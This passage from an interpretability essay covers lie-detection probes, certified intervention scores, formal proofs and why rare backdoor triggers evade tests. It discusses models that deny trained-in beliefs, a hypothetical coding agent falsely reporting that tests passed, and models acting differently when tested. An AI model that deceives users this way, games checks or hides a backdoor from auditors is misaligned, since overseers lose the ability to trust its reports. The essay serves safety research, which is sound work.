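| Unrelated questions | 0.85 | 0.50 | 0.93 | 0.62 |

All the detectors did much worse on trained lies. The two probes rank trained lies equally well, so the Apollo probe's near-chance accuracy is partly due to its threshold. A fourth detector, a language model that reads the written reasoning, reached 0.82, but selecting runs by their reasoning favoured it.

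The results for prompted lies were more encouraging. Across 31 models with 2 billion to a trillion parameters, all four detectors worked better on more capable models. This would make sense if capable models represented their own dishonesty more clearly, but it doesn't show that lies of every kind share a mechanism. When the researchers put the gender secret into a prompt instead of training it in, the "did you lie?" probe still reached 0.85, while the Apollo probe and the unrelated questions stayed near chance. So fine-tuning seems to have obscured something that the "did you lie?" probe detects, while the other two methods did poorly on this type of lie whether it was prompted or trained in.

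Cooney and colleagues conclude that current detectors cannot support confident claims about what a model believes, although they might still help as one auditing tool among several. They also describe a circular problem. To prove that a model is lying, we must already have some way to detect what it believes, so the examples are limited to lies we can already detect.

Their gender models would suit a swap experiment, because the model's belief about the user's gender affects its translations but not its denial. We could take an internal value from a prompt in which the user says he is a man, and insert it while the model translates the sentence about the bakery. If that value represents the belief, "allée" should change to "allé" in the translation. The same swap should leave the denial unchanged.

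### A predictor designed to be honest

*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) proposes avoiding the problem by training a system that has no reason to deceive. The system would estimate the probability that statements are true, and its training would never reward it for the consequences of its answers. The training data would distinguish "this author wrote X" from "X is true", so that the system learns to explain what people write without imitating it.

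The variables in the proposal's causal models are statements about the world, not activations. Agents' beliefs and intentions are treated as unobservable variables whose probability the system can only infer. Bengio and colleagues list causal abstraction in a footnote, among the tools they expect to need eventually but leave out of scope.

The omission affects what we could verify. The system's answer to "X is true" is an output, and we would like to know whether it reflects what the network represents about X. This is the problem of the diamond and the reporter again. Bengio and colleagues require the system to express its explanations in statements whose probabilities must be consistent, which they describe as a partial remedy. They acknowledge that the network could still hold beliefs it never puts into words. In their safety argument, they try to avoid having to read such beliefs by assuming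 that serious harm would require many coordinated errors, which are unlikely to arise if training never selects for them.

### Which words need a model of the person

Mental words differ in how much of their meaning lies inside the network:

| Word | What we would test in the model | Do we need a model of the person? |
|---|---|---|
| Belief | A variable that affects actions as well as statements | No |
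| Lie | A statement that contradicts the belief variable | No |
| Goal | A variable that changes choices across many tasks | No, but labels are scarce |
| Intention to mislead | Whether the statement depends on what the model expects the listener to believe | Only the model's own picture of the person |
| Deception | All of the above | Yes, because the person must end up with a false belief |

Intention is the hardest of the variables we can test by intervening on the network's internals. Suppose we swap in "the user has already approved the work", and the coding agent then reports the failure honestly. By the definition from the war game, it was lying to get approval. But it might have learned only that the word "passed" leads to approval, without representing what the user would think. To distinguish these, we need cases in which the user's approval doesn't depend on believing the agent's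 report, such as a user who distrusts the agent's reports and approves work only after reading the log. An agent that lies to change the user's beliefs should have no reason to lie to that user, while one that has only learned to write "passed" may do it anyway.

To define deception, we also need a causal model of the user. This model is an ordinary scientific hypothesis, since we can't inspect or overwrite a person's beliefs directly. Under the behavioural definition, the user believes that the tests passed if she approves the work now but would have refused it after seeing the failure. We could estimate this by showing the log to only some users. A user who approves everything without reading it has no such belief, so the agent would not have deceived him, even if its activations and statement were the same.

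## From tested inputs to a guarantee

Nobody can run every possible swap on a language model, so its interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) always comes from a sample. A high score covers the swaps we ran, but for safety we usually care about inputs that nobody tried.

Suppose a network follows the proposed algorithm except on 1 input in 10,000, where a trigger, such as an unusual phrase, causes some other behaviour. If we draw the base and source at random, the chance that at least one of them contains the trigger is 1 − 0.9999², or about 2 in 10,000. Even if all of those swaps fail, IIA is 99.98%. A researcher who runs 1,000 swaps has an 82% chance of never sampling the trigger, and one who runs 10,000 still has a 14% chance. Reporting the worst result in the sample instead of the average doesn't help if no sampled input contains the trigger.

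Suppose we run 10,000 swaps and they all agree. If the true failure rate is p, the chance of a clean result is (1 − p)^10,000, which falls to 5% when p is about 0.03%. We can therefore be 95% confident that the failure rate is no higher than 0.03%. As a rule of thumb, this limit is 3 divided by the number of clean tests. The trigger spoils only 0.02% of swaps, so this result does not rule it out. We would need about 15,000 clean swaps to do that with the same confidence, and 3 million to rule out a failure rate of one in a million.

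These limits apply only to the distribution we drew the inputs from. If the trigger is a password that never occurs in our test prompts, we learn nothing about it however many clean swaps we run, and anyone planting a backdoor would choose a trigger like that. The problem also arises without an attacker, since the hand-built equality network agrees with the circuit on 0s and 1s but not on numbers in the hundreds.

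### Certifying a score

The calculation above also assumes we decided on 10,000 swaps in advance. In practice, researchers watch the results come in, stop when the score looks convincing, and test more wherever they suspect a failure. *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (Asiaee, 2026) presents a statistical method that accounts for these habits.

The researcher first declares a distribution of inputs, a distribution of interventions, and a score between 0 and 1 for each test. The method then certifies a claim about the average score over those distributions, such as "IIA is at least 90%, with 95% confidence". If the number of tests n is fixed in advance, a standard result called Hoeffding's inequality gives the margin of error:

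margin = √( ln(2/δ) / 2n )

Here δ is the chance of error we accept. With 10,000 tests and δ = 0.05, the margin is 1.4 percentage points. This is much wider than the 0.03% above because the formula does not account for how little the scores vary.

Each look at the results is another chance to be misled. Asiaee's solution is a *confidence sequence*, a series of intervals, one after each test, with at least a 95% chance that all of them contain the true value. The simplest version divides the 5% chance of error among the looks, allowing 3.04% for the first test, 0.76% for the second, 0.34% for the third, and so on. We can then stop testing whenever we like, but this widens the margin after 10,000 tests from 1.4 points to 3.4.

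A second version is based on betting. For each possible value of the average score, a hypothetical gambler starts with £1 and bets against that value. If the value is correct, the bets are fair, and the gambler has at most a 1 in 20 chance of ever reaching £20. We can therefore discard any value whose gambler has reached £20, no matter when we look. If nearly every swap succeeds, the gamblers betting against low values soon reach £20, so we can discard those values after few tests. In Asiaee's experiments, this version needed 10 to 30 times fewer tests than the simpler one.

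The method also lets researchers look for failures without distorting the estimate. Suppose we take half of our draws from a suspicious kind of source that makes up 1 in 10,000 of the declared distribution. If we give each of these draws a weight of about 0.0002 and each of the others a weight of about 2, the weighted average still estimates the score for the declared distribution. In Asiaee's tests, though, a sampler that learned from earlier failures needed more samples than plain random sampling. It needed a median of 118 samples, compared with 88, to show that a poor explanation scored below 70%, and 3,800, compared with 1,217, to certify a good explanation at 90%.

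Asiaee's main experiment used a network that recognises handwritten digits. Its high-level models were reduced versions of the network rather than readable algorithms, and kept 64, 128 or 256 of the 512 neurons in one layer. The best one kept the 256 neurons whose activations varied most. When each test swapped about 10% of those neurons, the reduced network agreed with the original an estimated 99% of the time, and 64 samples were enough to certify agreement of at least 90%. When each test swapped about half of them, agreement fell to 69%, and none of the reduced networks reached 90%. So whether an explanation of a network passes can depend on which swaps we declare.

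In a second experiment, on GPT-2-small's indirect object task, Asiaee copied the activations of 13 attention heads from an intact prompt into a corrupted one. After 357 samples, the method certified that this restores, on average, at least 95% of the model's preference for the right name.

A certificate covers one claim, chosen in advance. Researchers who use distributed alignment search (DAS) often try many layers and subspace sizes and then report the best one, which makes it look better than it is. Asiaee's simplest correction divides the accepted chance of error by the number of candidates. The certified levels are also too low to rule out a rare trigger, since an explanation that fails on one swap in twenty can still satisfy "at least 95%".

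### What a certificate takes for granted

Asiaee distinguishes *estimation*, which is measuring how often a given swap has the predicted effect, from *identification*, which is determining whether the proposed variable captures the network's real causal structure. More samples solve the estimation problem but may not help at all with identification.

In the search for a carry variable in Llama, even the map that made the supposed carry add 7 succeeded on over 96% of swaps. With enough samples, we could probably certify that this map works at least 95% of the time. The certificate would be correct even though the model probably doesn't use the variable, and further testing would only make our estimate of the success rate more precise.

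A position paper from May 2026 argues that researchers should disclose their identification assumptions. For the carry, a researcher would have to write something like "We assume that if a linear map makes the swaps work, the model itself uses the variable. We also assume that the swaps do not activate pathways that are inactive in ordinary runs." Readers could then see which further checks matter, such as deleting the dimensions found with the map or clamping later neurons to their normal ranges.

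Asiaee's own checklist mostly concerns estimation. Asiaee asks researchers to state both distributions and the score, report a confidence sequence and not just one number, and say how they directed the sampling. Researchers who scanned many components should correct for having done so, or say that their intervals are optimistic. A paper could follow every item and still describe a mechanism that the network doesn't have, so we need both kinds of disclosure.

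### Predicting mistakes on unfamiliar inputs

Geiger, Harding and Icard responded to the proof that any network can be matched to any algorithm by arguing that a good explanation should help predict behaviour on new inputs. Huang, Tao and colleagues (2025) tested a version of this idea in *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors*, asking whether a variable found on familiar prompts could predict which unfamiliar prompts the model would get wrong.

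Their most successful method works as follows:

1. Use DAS on ordinary prompts to find where the model stores a variable, such as whether a price is above the lower limit.
2. Run the model on a new prompt and record the value stored there.
3. Insert that value into several ordinary prompts that the model answers correctly.
4. Count how often the result is what the algorithm predicts.

If the count is low, the model has probably not computed the variable properly on the new prompt, so its answer is more likely to be wrong.

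Huang and colleagues mainly used Llama-3-8B-Instruct. They gave it five tasks and changed the prompts for each in two ways. The changes left the task the same but made the model less accurate. The researchers compared their method with the model's confidence in its answer and with a probe trained to predict correctness from the last token of the prompt. In the table, 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The confidence column shows the best of four variants.

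| Task and change | Model's accuracy | Confidence | Probe | Swapping the variable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Price range, new currency format | 96% → 91% | 0.63 | 0.63 | 0.86 |
| Indirect object, names from another language | 98% → 83% | 0.77 | 0.61 | 1.00 |
| Recalling facts, different examples in the prompt | 90% → 78% | 0.74 | 0.86 | 0.93 |
| Multiple choice, distracting text added | 65% → 55% | 0.77 | 0.69 | 0.81 |
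| Following an instruction, greater length | 97% → 96% | 0.93 | 0.83 | 0.86 |

Swapping the variable was the best method in eight of the ten settings. The price task shows why swapping is useful. On the original prompts, the probe scored higher than swapping, 0.96 against 0.91, but it dropped to 0.63 when the currency format changed. It had apparently learned something that correlated with correct answers only in the original format.

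This is good evidence that variables with a causal role predict success on new inputs more reliably than features that merely correlate with it. The advantage was smaller for multiple-choice questions, where the researchers knew only part of the algorithm.

A higher IIA was usually associated with better predictions, but not once IIA was close to 1. Some sites in early layers had a high IIA but predicted mistakes poorly. Huang and colleagues suggest that the model computes those variables easily whether or not it goes on to answer correctly. So we can't infer from a high IIA alone that an explanation will carry over to new inputs. When two sites have a similar IIA, the researchers suggest preferring the one that better predicts the model's mistakes.

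The method might also help with rare triggers, because it can check each input as it arrives. Suppose a trigger makes the model answer "no" even though its stored variable still corresponds to "yes". After the swap, the model would answer "yes" on the ordinary prompts, and the disagreement with its original "no" would expose the problem. But if the trigger also changed the stored variable to correspond to "no", the answers would agree and the check would find nothing. The check also requires several extra model runs for every input, and Huang and colleagues did not try it on planted triggers.

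### Covering every input

Program analysts can establish facts about all of a program's inputs without running the program on any of them. Their main framework is *abstract interpretation*, which Patrick and Radhia Cousot introduced in 1977. It replaces a program's values with simpler ones and runs the program on those. *Static Analysis for Probabilistic Programs* (2019) defines an abstract interpretation as consistent if its output agrees with the real program's output for every possible input.

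The standard example replaces whole numbers with their signs. To show that x·x + 1 is positive for all of the infinitely many whole numbers x, we need to check only three cases. If x is positive or negative, x·x is positive, and if x is zero, x·x is zero. Adding 1 gives a positive number in each case.

Because the analysis tracks only signs, it can raise false alarms. If x is positive, it treats x − x as a positive number minus a positive number, which could have any sign, so it can't prove that the answer is always zero. *Elusive but Coverable* (2026) explains that abstract interpretations are sound by construction, meaning that whatever they prove about a program is true of it. They can rarely prove everything that is true of it.

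Constructive abstraction is the exact relation between a network and an algorithm. Abstract interpretation is a special case in which the models contain no loops and each high-level variable matches a single low-level one. Constructive abstraction requires the network and the algorithm to agree on every matched intervention, so it guarantees their agreement on all the inputs that the definition covers. Average agreement over a sample of interventions does not provide this guarantee.

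Palumbo, Mangal and colleagues (2024), in *Validating Mechanistic Interpretations*, borrow the framework of abstract interpretation but relax it in the same way. An explanation must match the network with probability at least 1 − ε, which they estimate from test inputs. Their requirements are stricter than a high IIA because they also compare intermediate results. Each step must be accurate both by itself and when chained with the steps before it. Ten steps that each fail on 1% of inputs could together fail on as many as 10%. They applied these conditions to two small transformers, one of which decides whether ten simple logical conditions on five variables can all be true at once.

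In *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026) obtain proofs for small image-recognition networks. They look for a *circuit*, a subset of the network's neurons or filters that gives nearly the same output as the full network when everything else is held constant. To prove that a circuit is faithful, they join it to the full network so that both receive the same image. A program called a verifier then determines whether any image within a small distance of a chosen one makes the two outputs differ by more than a set tolerance.

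Across four sets of images, only 9.5% to 46.5% of the circuits chosen by testing sample images stayed faithful throughout the region. All the circuits found with the verifier did, and they were only slightly larger. On one set, though, finding a circuit with the verifier took about 50 minutes on average, compared with a quarter of a second by testing samples.

Hadad and colleagues also proved faithfulness when the left-out components vary over all the values they take in a region. This is closer to what causal abstraction requires because it covers a continuous range of interventions. But each guarantee applies only near the chosen images, so a trigger that looks nothing like them could still exist. A circuit is still a network, though a smaller one, and someone has to work out what it computes. The researchers acknowledge that current verifiers remain limited for the most advanced models.

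### Using an explanation to shorten a proof

If we understand how a network works, we may be able to prove something about its behavior on all inputs without checking each one. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024), Gross, Agrawal and colleagues tried this on 151 transformers trained to output the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63. Each has one layer, one attention head and about 8,300 weights.

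The explanation is simple. The attention head gives more weight to larger numbers, by a factor of about 3.4 for each increase of one, and copies the number to which it gives the most weight. The researchers used different amounts of this explanation to prove lower limits on accuracy:

| Proof | Arithmetic operations | Accuracy proved, on average |
|---|---|---|
| Run the model on all 16.8 million inputs | about 140 trillion | 99.9% |
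| Separate the model into its parts and check each exhaustively | about 34 million | 95.3% |
| Also use the explanation of what the parts do | about 2 million | 70.2% |

Even the second proof takes about one four-millionth of the computation needed to run every input. But the limits get weaker as the proofs get shorter, because the explanation behind a proof leaves something out, and the proof must assume that whatever is left out behaves as badly as possible. Small unexplained effects in different parts of the model might cancel out in practice, but unless we know how they combine, we have to assume that they add up. Gross and colleagues identify this as a central obstacle, and it gets worse as the number of components grows.

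Ayonrinde and Jaburi see compact proofs as a way to grade explanations, because a better explanation allows a tighter limit, a shorter proof, or both. This puts contrived explanations at a disadvantage. For example, the map in the matching theorem is a table that we fill in by running the algorithm on every input, so it would probably not shorten a proof.

However, these proofs don't rule out rare triggers. A proven accuracy of 95.3% allows errors on about 790,000 of the 16.8 million inputs, while a trigger present in 1 input in 10,000 would affect only about 1,700. To rule out such a trigger, we would have to run every input or find a much tighter proof.

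The models are also tiny. GPT-2-small, itself far smaller than current models, has about 15,000 times as many weights.

### Building the structure in

We can also train a network to follow a chosen algorithm, instead of searching a finished network for one. Geiger and colleagues introduced this method, *interchange intervention training*, in 2022. We first choose the algorithm and decide which neurons will hold each variable. During training, we make the same swap in the algorithm and in the network, then adjust the network's weights to move its output closer to the algorithm's. DAS instead keeps the weights fixed and adjusts the alignment map.

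For the equality circuit, we might reserve two neurons for B1, the comparison of the first pair. Training penalises the network whenever we swap their values and the resulting answer differs from the one the circuit predicts. A network that computes B1 without using it, as the copying circuit does with D1, would therefore do badly.

Fixing the neurons before training makes a claim of implementation easier to trust in one respect, because nobody can choose a flexible map afterwards or report the best of a hundred sites. Networks with a known structure are also useful for checking interpretability methods, as when Sutter and colleagues compared linear maps with more flexible ones.

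A high IIA is weaker evidence when we have trained the network to achieve it. We then need to test the network on swaps and inputs not used in training, and look for other pathways to the output. In the audit of 50 image networks, ten had a bit that held the right value while the output used a second pathway. Interchange intervention training would penalise a pathway that always bypassed the bit, but it might miss one that is active only on unusual inputs.

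Whoever chooses the structure also has to know which algorithm they want. Tomaszewski notes in *Can Neural Networks Learn by Experimenting on Themselves?* (2026) that the researcher supplies the high-level model, and training only imposes it. This is practical for comparing two pairs of objects, but nobody can write down the whole algorithm for a general-purpose assistant. We could try to impose a small part of it, such as the rule that a model's actions don't depend on whether it thinks it is being tested.

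Even then, rare triggers are a problem in training as well as in testing. If 1 input in 10,000 contains a trigger, only about 2 in 10,000 random training swaps involve it, so training does little to correct errors on those swaps. If the trigger never appears in the training data, training does not directly penalise the behaviour it switches on.
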